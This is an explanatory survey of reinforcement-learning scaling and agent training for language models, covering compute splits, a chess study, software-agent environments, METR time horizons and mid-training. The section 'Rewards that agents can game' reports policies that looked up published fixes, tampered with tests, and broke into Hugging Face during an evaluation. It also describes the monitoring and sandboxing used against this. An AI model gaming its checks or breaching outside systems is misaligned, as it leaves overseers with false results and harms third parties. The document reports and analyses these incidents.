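A simpler argument for a slowdown doesn't depend on the slope of any curve. In 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* pointed out that RL compute could grow much faster than total training compute only while it was a small share of the total. OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 with ten times as much RL compute, while total training compute for the largest models was growing about fourfold a year.

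If RL compute kept growing tenfold every four months, it would grow a thousandfold a year, while total training compute would grow about fourfold. Starting from a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs, RL would catch up with the total in about 10 months, and starting from a thousandth, in about 15. After that, RL compute could grow only as fast as the total, so a tenfold increase would take about 20 months instead of four.

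It was uncertain how much compute RL used at the start of this period. Epoch AI estimated that RL for DeepSeek-R1 had used about 20% as much compute as pretraining, while Khatri and colleagues give 3.75% for R1-Zero. The figure was under 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra and under 0.01% for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, but both models had first learned from reasoning written by other models. Epoch AI also thought that a shortage of suitable problems might slow RL progress before compute growth slowed, or that better data and algorithms might keep progress fast afterward.

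A laboratory can postpone the slowdown by moving compute from pretraining to RL, but this is a one-time gain. SemiAnalysis estimates that post-training and RL rose from 5% to 55% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute, an elevenfold increase in share on top of the growth in total compute. Moving the remaining 45% to them would less than double their compute, before any further growth in the total.

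### The chess study and its joint law

Shen and colleagues directly studied how much RL a given base model should get, which none of the work above shows. They used chess, where models are small enough to train many times. They pretrained models with between 5 million and 1 billion parameters on up to 52 billion tokens of human games. For four of the sizes, they took checkpoints from different points in pretraining, gave each the same SFT, and ran RL for 1,000 to 5,000 steps. This produced 36 combinations of pretraining and RL.

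For each model size and total budget, the study looked for the split of compute between pretraining and RL that gave the highest accuracy with one attempt per puzzle. On small budgets, the best split put nearly all the compute into pretraining, because extra RL could not make up for weak pretraining. As budgets grew, additional pretraining helped less and less, and RL's share of the best split rose, from 5% to 32% for the model with 20 million parameters.

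RL looked much less useful with 16 attempts per puzzle. The smallest of the four models improved sharply at first, but the larger models' scores stayed almost flat, and some fell slightly. Extra pretraining often helped these models more than the same amount of RL. The best split between pretraining and RL therefore depends on whether users will accept only one attempt or can check several and keep the best.

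The researchers summarised the one-attempt results in a joint law:

$$R(C,N,T)=f\big(L(N,T)\big)+g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10}C-\log_{10}C_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

C is the RL compute, N the number of parameters, T the number of pretraining tokens and L the pretraining loss. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 operations. The function f converts the loss into the accuracy a model reaches with C_ref of RL compute, and g gives how many points of accuracy the model gains from each tenfold increase in RL compute.

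Better pretraining improves both a model's accuracy after RL and how fast it improves during RL. Lower pretraining loss predicted higher accuracy after RL almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.99 at the reference amount. It predicted accuracy before RL less well, so the loss contains information about a model's potential that a test before RL can miss. Models pretrained on more tokens also improved faster during RL, with a correlation of 0.84 between the slope and the logarithm of the token count. Model size had a smaller effect on the slope.

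Shen and colleagues then used the law to predict the best split between pretraining and RL at budgets and model sizes they had not tried. The predicted RL share rose from about 20% for a 50-million-parameter model to 28% for one with 680 million. The best ratio of pretraining tokens to parameters stayed close to the one researchers already use for pretraining alone. So in this setting, a developer planning a lot of RL has no reason to pretrain the model differently.

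### Easy puzzles and hard puzzles

The chess experiments also showed which moves RL made more likely. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% probability into the top three, but it also more often strengthened a wrong favourite. Strengthening wrong favourites helps explain the flat results with 16 attempts, since RL lets the model solve some new puzzles but makes it less likely to solve others by chance.

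RL also improved the continuations the models wrote out before choosing a move. These continuations covered more alternatives at each point and predicted the opponent's replies better, but they did not extend further ahead, and lines of more than five moves remained difficult.

To test whether the law held outside chess, the team pretrained a 1-billion-parameter language model on 200 billion tokens, mostly mathematical text. They took 14 versions saved during pretraining, fine-tuned each on worked solutions, and trained it with RL on about 25,000 problems. Lower loss again predicted higher accuracy after RL, and versions with more pretraining again improved faster. The pattern is therefore less likely to be specific to chess, but the team tested only one model size, so they couldn't confirm how the best split changes with scale.

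The percentages are a poor guide to commercial models because the chess models were small and chess has exact grading, a tiny vocabulary and no need for outside knowledge. The split also counts only arithmetic operations. RL usually keeps hardware less busy than pretraining does, so its 32% of the operations could take up a larger share of the time or money.

### Model size, problem supply and sampling

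Tan, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, measured the effect of size in real language models. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics and fitted the failure rate L with a power law:

$$\log L=-k(N)\log C+E(N),\qquad k(N)=\frac{K_{\max}}{1+N_0/N}$$

E(N) sets the starting level for each model size, and k(N) measures how efficiently a model of that size learns. With k = 0.1, ten times as much compute removes about a fifth of the failures. Larger models had a higher k, but the advantage levelled off beyond about 32 billion parameters. When compute was limited, the 32-billion-parameter model beat the 72-billion-parameter one because it could train for more steps with the same compute. Llama 3 models followed the same form of curve but were less accurate overall.

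Tan and colleagues also found that good problems can be reused many times, at least in mathematics, which makes running out of them less of a concern. With the total number of training examples held constant, using each problem up to 25 times caused no clear loss in performance, but the model overfitted when each was used 100 times.

*IsoCompute Playbook* (Cheng, Xie and colleagues, 2026) studies how many attempts to make at each problem, using about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It defines the compute budget as the number of problems per step, times the attempts at each problem, times the number of steps. As the budget grew, the best number of attempts rose and then levelled off. On fairly easy problems it levelled off at about 512, far above the 16 that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, and on hard problems it levelled off sooner.

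More attempts per problem mainly made the model more reliable on easy problems and helped it find rare solutions on hard ones. Khatri and colleagues had seen almost no effect from changing the number of attempts, but they tried only 8 to 32 and kept the total batch size fixed. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, training only on problems that the starting model had failed 128 times made models forget how to solve easier ones. Mixing in some easier problems largely prevented this.

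### Paying for feedback

When the grader is a model, it needs some of the compute. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm and Kao, 2026) divided the compute budget between writing rollouts, updating the policy and scoring. With a 3-billion-parameter policy and rewards computed by simple rules, the runs with the highest training reward usually spent about 72% of the compute on updates. When a 7-billion-parameter model graded each step of the reasoning, that share was 44%, because the grader used part of the budget.

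It is still unclear whether step-by-step grading is worth the compute it uses. On two mathematics benchmarks, the best run with that grader averaged 71.4%, compared with 70.8% for the best run with a plain right-or-wrong reward. The benchmarks had 500 questions in total, so each score has a standard error of about two points and the difference could easily be chance. Wilhelm and Kao also trained only small add-on sets of weights, not the whole model. Their compute accounting is more useful than their percentages because it shows that two runs with the same total compute can include very different amounts of practice.

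### How far the curves can be trusted

The longest-range test used agents that learned games with no pretraining. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind studied agents playing Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. They rated agents by how often one outscored another on the same levels, because average scores didn't grow smoothly enough to extrapolate.

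| Study | Range used for the fit | Range predicted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model | First 50,000 GPU-hours | Up to 100,000 (2 times) | Close match |
| Khatri and colleagues, Llama 4 Scout | First 16,000 GPU-hours | Up to 45,000 (2.8 times) | Close match |
| Tan and colleagues | Models up to 32 billion parameters | 72 billion (2.25 times) | Close match |
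| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 10^17 operations | 10^18 (10 times) | Win rates off by about 6 points |
| Zheng and colleagues | Up to 10^17 operations | 10^19 (100 times) | Win rates off by about 11 points |

At 100 times the compute, the forecasts were too optimistic in both games. In Craftax, the best model size also went down for a while as compute grew. Agents were giving up fighting for finding the dungeon, both of which earn rewards, and the smaller model made this switch with less compute because it got more practice from the same amount. Zheng and colleagues doubt that any single law covers all environments.

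The form of the curve matters more the further a forecast reaches. In the example with a 60% ceiling, a straight line through the midpoint with the same slope would predict 86% at 1,000,000 GPU-hours. The chess law is also a straight line, which the researchers used because most of their runs stopped well before levelling off. Tan and colleagues' power law has no ceiling, since its failure rate shrinks towards zero. All three forms can fit the middle of a run well and still give different predictions for the next hundredfold increase in compute.

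In these tests, no forecast for a language model extended even three times beyond the range of the data used to fit it. Ord's claim that RL would need a millionfold increase in compute to match the gain from one GPT generation extrapolates much further, as would a confident prediction that returns will continue. The language-model fits also come from mathematics and some programming tasks, where a model writes one response and gets one score. Khatri and colleagues left multi-turn RL and RL with tools to future work, so their curves don't yet cover the tasks developers use to train agents.

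## From single answers to long tasks: training agents in environments, 2025 to 2026

An agent that repairs software may take hundreds of turns before a grader can score its work. Developers train it with the same policy gradient they use for single answers, but each score is now the training signal for far more decisions, and someone has to build the environment in which the agent trains.

### One episode, from bug report to reward

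Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on a model with about a trillion parameters, describes this kind of training in detail. Each software problem comes in a container, an isolated copy of a computer system that holds a project's code from before its developers fixed a particular bug. The model gets a written description of the bug and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files.

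Suppose a user has reported that a calendar program rejects 29 February. An episode might go like this:

1. The policy writes some reasoning and a command that searches the code for the function that checks dates.
2. The container runs the command, and the output joins the text that the policy reads before its next turn. This output is the observation.
3. The policy opens the file, reproduces the bug, edits the function and runs the project's existing tests, reading the result each time before it decides what to do next.
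4. The episode ends when the policy stops calling tools or runs out of turns, text or time.
5. A grader runs tests that the policy hasn't seen. Some of them failed before the developers' own fix and passed after it, so they show whether the bug is gone. Others passed both before and after, so they show whether the policy has broken something else.

In the simplest scheme, the reward is 1 if all these tests pass and 0 otherwise. RL then changes the probabilities of the tokens the policy wrote. The output of the policy's commands stays in the context, but most methods leave it out of the update (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025, *SkyRL-Agent*).

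Microsoft AI keeps every earlier step in the context, which becomes very long by turn 200. Other agents summarise or drop old material as they go, so the context at the end of an episode no longer matches what the policy was given at earlier steps. Cao and colleagues therefore store each call to the model separately, with its exact input and output.

### One score for hundreds of turns

The hard part is deciding which turns deserve the credit. Microsoft AI spreads it evenly over every turn, as GRPO does over the tokens of a single answer. Cao and colleagues do much the same, with a baseline that leaves out the attempt being judged:

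$$A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{j\neq i}r_j$$

Here r_i is the reward for attempt i, n is the number of attempts at the same problem and A_i is the advantage. If 2 of 8 attempts fix the bug, each success has an advantage of 1 − 1/7, or about +0.86, and each failure has −2/7, or about −0.29. In a successful attempt of 249 turns, the turn in which the agent found the faulty line and a turn it wasted on the wrong file both get +0.86.

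Averaging over attempts separates useful turns from wasted ones, but it can require a great many attempts. Suppose that reproducing the bug before editing raises the success rate from 20% to 30%. With about 150 attempts of each kind, the difference would be only twice its standard error. If each attempt lasts 93 minutes, those 300 attempts take about 460 hours of agent time. A policy learns many habits from the same attempts, so the agent time per habit is lower, but each attempt provides very weak evidence about any single decision.

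Giving each attempt a single score can also reinforce the wrong behaviour. Long attempts are more likely to hit the limit on turns or text, and if every attempt that hits the limit counts as a failure, the policy may learn to reason less and take fewer actions. Cao and colleagues exclude such attempts from the update but still count their rewards towards the baseline for the others. Grading every step would give a more precise signal, but Wilhelm and Kao's experiments in mathematics didn't show that it was worth the compute.

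### Fixing bugs with RL alone

Cao and colleagues tested whether RL could train a software agent without demonstrations. They started from Qwen3-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and used about 4,500 problems built from real code. Training ran for 125 steps, with 8 attempts at each of 64 problems per step, or 64,000 attempts in all. The resulting model, SA-SWE-32B, fixed 39.4% of the 500 human-checked bugs in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 24.4% for Qwen3-32B.

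Qwen3-32B was bad at navigating large projects and tended to read files chunk by chunk until it ran out of context. With only a command line, it left about 50 of every 64 training problems unsolved. For training, the researchers gave it a search tool that analyzes the structure of code and suggests what to look for next. They also added hints when a tool call failed or when the model was about to run out of turns. In the final test, the model did about as well without the search tool.

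The table compares models that ran in the same simple setup, with a command line and a file editor.

| Model | How its developers trained it | SWE-bench Verified | Training cost (GPU-hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Starting point for the two RL runs below | 24.4% | – |
| DeepSWE | RL on the same 4,500 problems | 36.4% | 9,180 |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | SFT on 5,016 attempts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 38% | Not reported |
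| SA-SWE-32B | RL with the search tool and hints | 39.4% | 4,601 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | Qwen's own training for coding | 45.0% | Not reported |

A score on 500 bugs has a standard error of about two points, so the 15-point gain from RL is real. But the table doesn't show that RL beats imitating a stronger model, because the two scores, 39.4% and 38%, are too close to separate and the model trained by imitation started from an older Qwen. Qwen's own coding model outscored both with slightly fewer parameters.

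Other open work is further evidence that RL can improve an agent that already succeeds some of the time. *SWE-Universe* (2026) reports that a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model's score rose from about 32% to 42% on a version of SWE-bench with several programming languages, after RL with up to 200 turns per attempt. The training set excluded problems that were too easy or too hard for the starting model. *AgentGym-RL* (2025) handles long episodes by allowing only a few turns at first and raising the limit during training, also without SFT. The failed run in *What Broke & Why* had a smaller model, far fewer problems and no comparable help, so these successes don't contradict it.

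### Where imitation has to come first

Surge AI, which sells training environments, wanted to train a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model on office tasks that usually take at least 25 to 40 turns across spreadsheets, calendars, files and other tools. The company couldn't start with RL because, with pass-or-fail grading, the model earned a reward on only 16.8% of the training tasks in four attempts. A smaller 35-billion-parameter model did so on 2.4%.

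Surge AI added an SFT stage so that the model could solve more of the tasks before RL began, and replaced pass-or-fail grading with partial credit, so that an attempt meeting 8 of 10 criteria earned 0.8. Partial credit raised the share of tasks with some reward to 82.7%. That doesn't guarantee progress towards complete solutions, because a policy can keep collecting points for the easy criteria. On the Manufactoria puzzles, partial credit stopped helping after about 100 steps. In Surge AI's run, though, the finished model completed more tasks. The base model and the SFT-only model often gathered the right evidence for a report but never wrote the file, whereas the model wrote the file and checked it after RL.

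*How to Train Your LLM Web Agent* (2025), a study by researchers at Mila and the business software company ServiceNow, examined how to divide compute between imitation and RL. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters first imitated one with 70 billion, then trained with RL on web tasks. The researchers sampled 1,370 training configurations because results depended heavily on the settings. Imitation followed by RL beat either method alone on both benchmarks. On the simpler one, MiniWoB++, it matched the best result of pure imitation with 55% of the compute. The switch to RL must therefore have come well before imitation reached its best score, so a developer who waits for imitation to level off before starting RL is probably wasting compute.

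Training for leading open models also builds up to agent tasks in stages. GLM-5, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, scored higher than any earlier open-weight model on a widely used index of benchmarks when it came out in February 2026. *GLM-5* (2026) describes RL first on reasoning problems, then on agent tasks, then on general requests. In Vending-Bench 2, where a model runs a simulated business for a long period, GLM-5 finished with $4,432, more than any other open model. It also did much better than its predecessor, GLM-4.7, on long tasks, though comparing the two finished models doesn't show how much of the gain came from RL.

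### What long tasks cost

The Microsoft AI data in Lambert's slides show how much longer a policy runs before it receives one score when it acts as an agent.

| Type of task | Median duration | Turns |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 2 minutes | 1 |
| Mathematics and science | 7 minutes | 1 |
| Tool use | 12 minutes | 13 |
| Competitive programming | 34 minutes | 1 |
| Web research | 51 minutes | 89 |
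| Web development | 58 minutes | 104 |
| Software engineering | 93 minutes | 249 |

A software engineering rollout takes about 13 times as long as one in mathematics. Even a single turn can be long, and a competitive programming problem takes 34 minutes in one turn. Lambert thinks rollouts lasting an hour or more probably run to millions of tokens. He doesn't count Microsoft AI among the frontier laboratories, whose tasks may take days.

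Long rollouts also waste hardware. If every processor waits for the slowest attempt in a batch, most sit idle, so developers keep training the policy while old attempts finish. Those attempts then come from an outdated version of the policy, so Microsoft AI discards any rollout whose policy is more than 40 updates behind. Cao and colleagues found that setting up containers and running tests, which don't need graphics processors, also caused delays. Overlapping that work with text generation made their rollouts about 1.55 times as fast.

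The environments take a lot of work to build because most candidates are unusable. Microsoft AI began with 102 million pull requests (proposed changes to public code). It kept 4.87 million that developers had accepted and that included tests and a link to a description of the problem. A language-model agent tried to build a working container for each of these and succeeded with 2.08 million. Only 745,452 had tests that clearly distinguished the broken code from the fixed code, and 265,617 passed the final checks, or about one in 380 of the original pull requests. Many of the working containers still came with useless descriptions such as "fix things", which another agent had to rewrite.

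Simulated office software is easier to produce in bulk. Microsoft AI generated more than 150 environments and 130,000 tasks from short descriptions in plain English. Language models wrote the tools and filled the databases. Such environments are useful only if they resemble the real systems closely enough.

Graders and supporting tools also need computing capacity. When Cao and colleagues trained a web-research agent, a second language model had to summarise every page it opened. With that model running on a single processor, each training step took about 35 minutes, compared with 10 minutes through a faster outside service. Too little capacity also harmed the training. Summaries timed out around step 30, so the agent received bad scores for failures it hadn't caused, and the run needed several steps to recover.

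These requirements slow RL down, but they aren't a reason to expect another method to replace it, because any method in which agents learn from their own attempts at long tasks also has to run those attempts and provide environments for them.

### Rewards that agents can game

A program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned model of human preferences. But an agent can act on its environment, which may include the answer or the checker. It may then earn a high score without doing the work the score should measure, which is called reward gaming or reward hacking.

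Microsoft AI found policies cheating in software training even though hidden tests graded every attempt. Some looked for the published fix instead of working one out, and others tampered with the tests. The company restricted network access, removed later versions of the code from the containers and restored the tests before grading. It also had a language model review rollouts and sent suspicious ones to people. The company acknowledges in its report that some forms of tampering remain hard to prevent.

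RL makes this worse. If one attempt in a thousand finds a shortcut and earns full reward, the update makes the shortcut more likely, just as it would with a good solution. Training favors shortcuts more on harder problems, because few legitimate attempts earn reward.

The same behaviour can make benchmark scores unreliable. When Cao and colleagues tested their web-research agent on difficult science questions, it sometimes found the benchmark's answers on public web pages. This inflated its score until they blocked the sites.

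Monitoring also takes compute. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during an evaluation. According to Lambert, OpenAI later said that monitoring its models' reasoning took about 20% as much compute as the work being monitored.

Gaming has therefore made RL harder without stopping it. With hidden tests and sealed containers, rewards are still accurate enough for training to produce large gains on new bugs. But these defences have to improve as the agents do. They also rely on the developer knowing what an honest solution looks like, and for a lot of valuable work, nobody can write that down as a test.

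### Work without a reliable check

The web-research agent also shows that when grading requires judgement, the measured gain can depend on the grader. Cao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a language model as the grader, then tested it on 500 hard questions. Accuracy rose from 12.6% to 18.8% when scored by the training grader, but only from 9.2% to between 10.2% and 11.0% when scored by a different, stricter one, a gain small enough to be chance. Much of the apparent progress came from answers that only the training grader accepted.

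Learned graders can be badly wrong about important matters such as safety. Microsoft AI compared its reward model, trained on human preferences, with separate safety judges. The reward model gave at least 3 out of 5 to 87.8% of the responses that broke the company's safety policy. The company therefore gives any response that fails the safety check the lowest possible reward, whatever its other scores. It combines several graders for helpfulness, honesty and style. It also reports that rewards from mechanical checks were harder to game and made training more stable.

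Developers can often make part of a vague task checkable. They can grade an office task against ten criteria, or compare a factual answer with a reference that another model has looked up and verified. This works less well when success takes months to show, as with choosing a research direction, or when experts disagree about what a good result is.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested them on tasks that are hard to score as well as on software (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

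But models are also improving on METR's hard-to-score tasks, and the evidence doesn't show a fixed limit on what RL can train models to do. The lack of a reliable check seems to slow progress, and it makes training depend more on pretraining and learned graders.

### Transfer beyond the trained tasks

Developers would need far fewer environments if skills learned in one carried over easily to others, but the open studies show little such transfer. SA-SWE-32B gained 15 points on SWE-bench Verified and at most 2.5 points on three other kinds of agent task, though Cao and colleagues describe it as generalising effectively. Its score on Terminal-Bench's 80 command-line tasks rose from 13.75% to 16.25%, a gain of two tasks. It rose from 15.8% to 17.0% on 812 web tasks and from 18.1% to 19.4% on 830 research questions. All three scores improved, but chance could explain each gain.

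They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a desktop computer, using just 32 tasks. Its reward rose steadily during training, but its accuracy barely changed even on new tasks of the same kind.

A model's skills can also depend on the format in which it learned them. Kimi-Dev and SWE-Swiss had reported scores of 48.6% and 45.0% on SWE-bench Verified, using a fixed procedure for finding and repairing each bug. When Cao and colleagues let the models choose their own actions in a simple loop, both struggled to call the tools correctly and scored much lower on the same bugs.

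Surge AI has better evidence of transfer. Its training raised the success rate on new tasks from its own collection by 17.3 percentage points. It also improved results on three outside benchmarks, by 9.6 points on Toolathlon, 5.3 on τ²-Bench and 3.5 on BFCL-V4. Surge AI says none of the three overlaps with its training tasks. But its collection is called "Enterprise Agents: Toolathlon", so the largest outside gain came on the benchmark the training most resembled. The gains also include the effect of SFT, and the company has a commercial interest in showing that its environments teach general skills.

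Training on reasoning problems seems to improve a model's agent skills more than training on agent tasks improves its reasoning. When Microsoft AI mixed mathematics, science and programming problems into its agent training, the RL run became more stable and the model improved at software engineering and tool use. The agent tasks did not change how well it answered single-turn science questions. Cheng and colleagues had found that mathematics training lowered one model's tool-use score and raised another's, so the benefit may depend on training on both kinds of task together.

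Microsoft AI also adapted a coding agent to work in spreadsheets. *Hill-climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* presents this as a test of whether coding skills transfer to office work. However, the company first gave the model more RL in an Excel environment. The coding agent may have been a good starting point, but the result doesn't show that coding practice alone would have been enough.

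Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) provides the best evidence across many commercial models, comparing trends on four measures. Progress sped up on three: Epoch AI's general capabilities index, METR's time horizons and an index of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump on these measures and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Progress did not speed up on the fourth, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning problem without outside tools. Recent RL training hasn't focused on this setup.

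WeirdML V2 grades its answers automatically, so a lack of reliable checks can't explain the result. It looks more like a failure of skills to transfer, even within programming. But the test has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change in trend hard to detect. Epoch AI also warns that its other three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where RL is easiest to apply.

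Skills therefore do transfer to new tasks, but transfer seems to weaken quickly as tasks become less like the ones in training. Developers can compensate by training on many more kinds of task, as GLM-5's and Microsoft AI's recipes do. This keeps pretraining followed by reinforcement learning useful, but it requires a continuing supply of new environments.

### What METR's time horizons say about RL

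METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how long a task an agent can handle. Evaluators record how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, then find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A four-hour horizon means that the model has an even chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person four hours, regardless of how long the model itself takes.

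Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026 that horizons on their largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

The growth rate is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the figures to allow for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but one plausible kind of systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people between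 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for models. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

These results don't show how much RL contributed, because METR tests finished models, and a longer horizon could come from better pretraining, more RL or more inference compute. Newsroom America credits RL with the gains in coding and mathematics, but that is the outlet's explanation, not a result of METR's tests. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models, but its data can't separate the effects of RL from those of other changes, since developers increased RL, had models write out their reasoning and gave them more inference compute at about the same time.

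Horizons were already growing exponentially before developers made RL a large part of training, so large-scale RL can't have started that growth. The AI safety researcher ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. He had thought that a large increase in RL might push the horizon to 8 hours by August 2025. It didn't, and he concluded that RL had come with somewhat faster progress but no very large jumps. A doubling time of 3.6 months, or about 110 days, is shorter still. But by 2026 OpenAI's pretraining was also improving much more quickly, so RL can't explain all of that acceleration.

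Benchmark horizons may also overstate what agents can do at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimated METR horizons with figures from OpenAI and Google on how AI performs inside those companies. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the gap may come from the estimates, which were converted from models' capability-index scores rather than measured by METR. But weak transfer would also produce a large gap, because the companies' own research is messier than a benchmark and much of it has no test for an agent to practise against.

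## How the two stages began to merge, 2025 to 2026

During RL, an agent may spend an hour or more on one attempt and receive only a single score to learn from. Developers therefore gain a lot by starting RL from a more capable model and by getting more information out of each attempt. Both aims led them to mix the two stages in 2025 and 2026. They moved agent data into pretraining, tried RL on partly trained base models, had teacher models score every token, and put the outputs of RL-trained models into the next model's pretraining data.

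### Mid-training

In mid-training, a model near the end of its pretraining keeps predicting the next token, but on data its developers have chosen to prepare it for RL. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes how the Chinese company Xiaomi trained a model on 22 trillion tokens of general pretraining data, then 4 trillion with extra code and about 5% synthetic reasoning data, then 1 trillion with longer documents.

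*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's recipe and explains why agent data needs its own stage, called mid-training. Pretraining usually handles text in pieces of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, which is too short for a software repository or a long agent session. SFT can use longer pieces, but a very long SFT stage can reduce what the model later gains from RL. NVIDIA's mid-training uses pieces of up to 256,000 tokens. About 41% of the data is proposed code changes with their discussions, 20% is whole repositories, and 10% is records of agents at work. Another 20% repeats pretraining data to preserve what the model has already learned. On the agent records, the model is trained to predict only what the agent wrote, because also training it to predict tool outputs made the results worse.

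The team tested the recipe on a 30-billion-parameter model. They applied the same supervised fine-tuning to the original model and to a version mid-trained on 500 billion tokens.

| Benchmark | Without mid-training | With mid-training |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6% | 23.6% |

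The share of problems solved at least once in several attempts also rose on all four benchmarks. In an earlier experiment with 100 billion tokens, agent records made up a tenth of the data but produced most of the gain on SWE-bench Verified. Mid-training raised the score from 59.7% to 60.5% without them and to 63.5% with the full mixture.

Those scores come from models after SFT, so they don't show what mid-training does for RL. *Agent Learning via Early Experience* (2025) tested this more directly. Some agents only imitated expert demonstrations. Others also learned, without any reward, by predicting or reflecting on the results of their own actions. All then went through the same RL on three benchmarks: online shopping, household tasks described in text, and search. The agents with early experience finished higher on all three, though their lead grew during RL in some cases and shrank in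 others.

The benefit of RL also depends on how much preparation the model has had. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), RL helped most when pretraining had included a few fairly hard problems. When 20% of the pretraining problems needed 7 to 10 operations, RL raised pass@128 by more than 22 points on problems needing 15 to 20. It added little when pretraining had already covered much of the harder material. Better preparation can therefore raise the final score while reducing the gain from RL, although in the chess study, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL.

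RL can fail if earlier training has not prepared the model for it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that in an earlier study, *OctoThinker* (2025), the same GRPO recipe greatly improved Qwen's reasoning but did nothing for Llama, which had not seen similar reasoning-heavy data. *OctoThinker* introduced a two-stage mid-training recipe to make Llama more suitable for RL. RL can work on Llama with the right preparation, as it did in Yuan and colleagues' experiment with string functions.

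Developers can also add reasoning data from the start of pretraining. In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) pretrained 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on a trillion tokens each. One model was trained only on general data, while the others were trained on a mixture containing 20% reasoning data. After SFT and RL, the models with early reasoning data led by 19% on expert-level benchmarks, and extra SFT didn't let the baseline catch up. But their pretraining included 200 billion tokens of reasoning data, probably far more than the 4.8 million SFT examples contained, so some of the lead may come from the amount of reasoning data rather than its timing.

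### RL before pretraining is finished

Mid-training changes the data but still trains the model to predict text. A more radical idea is to use RL on ordinary pretraining text, which would provide an internet-sized supply of training problems.

In *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025), the model writes reasoning before it predicts the next token and receives a reward if the prediction matches the actual text. The text provides the correct answers, so nobody has to write problems or graders.

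NVIDIA's *RLP* (2025) uses a more gradual reward. It measures how much a piece of reasoning, or "thought", improves the prediction of the text that follows:

$$r=\log p(\text{next text}\mid\text{context, thought})-\log p(\text{next text}\mid\text{context})$$

Suppose four thoughts about the same passage receive rewards of −0.80, −0.60, −0.20 and +0.05. The worst reduces the probability of the true continuation to about 45% of its value without a thought, and the best raises it by about 5%. Subtracting from each reward the average of the other three gives advantages of −0.55, −0.28, +0.25 and +0.58. Training then makes the third thought more likely even though it made the prediction worse, because two of the other three did more harm. The model can therefore improve before any of its thoughts help it predict the text.

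*RLP* reports a 19% gain in the average benchmark score of Qwen3-1.7B-Base. This is promising for a small model, but the model had already learned to predict text before the method was applied. The runs used between 170 million and 10 billion tokens, compared with trillions in ordinary pretraining. Compute is one obstacle to using many more. A model that writes 500 tokens of reasoning to predict one token uses hundreds of times as much compute on that token as ordinary pretraining does.

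In February 2026, *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* tested how early in pretraining ordinary RL can work. The Harvard University researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved copies along the way. They trained each copy on mathematics problems in three ways: with RL alone, with SFT alone, and with SFT followed by RL.

After only 4 billion tokens of pretraining, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2% to 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RL alone did about as well as SFT followed by RL, without using any worked solutions. The 18% is the best result from four runs. The researchers reported the best because, between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved a great deal and others hardly at all. Rewards during training looked nearly identical in good and bad runs, so a developer would have needed a separate test to tell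 them apart.

On MATH, which has harder problems, RL alone improved on the base model but did worse than SFT. The fuller version of *RL Excursions During Pre-Training*, from June 2026, reports two attempts to close this gap. Enlarging the model to 4 billion parameters raised its scores but not its gain from RL. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made the gain much larger, and RL alone then matched SFT.

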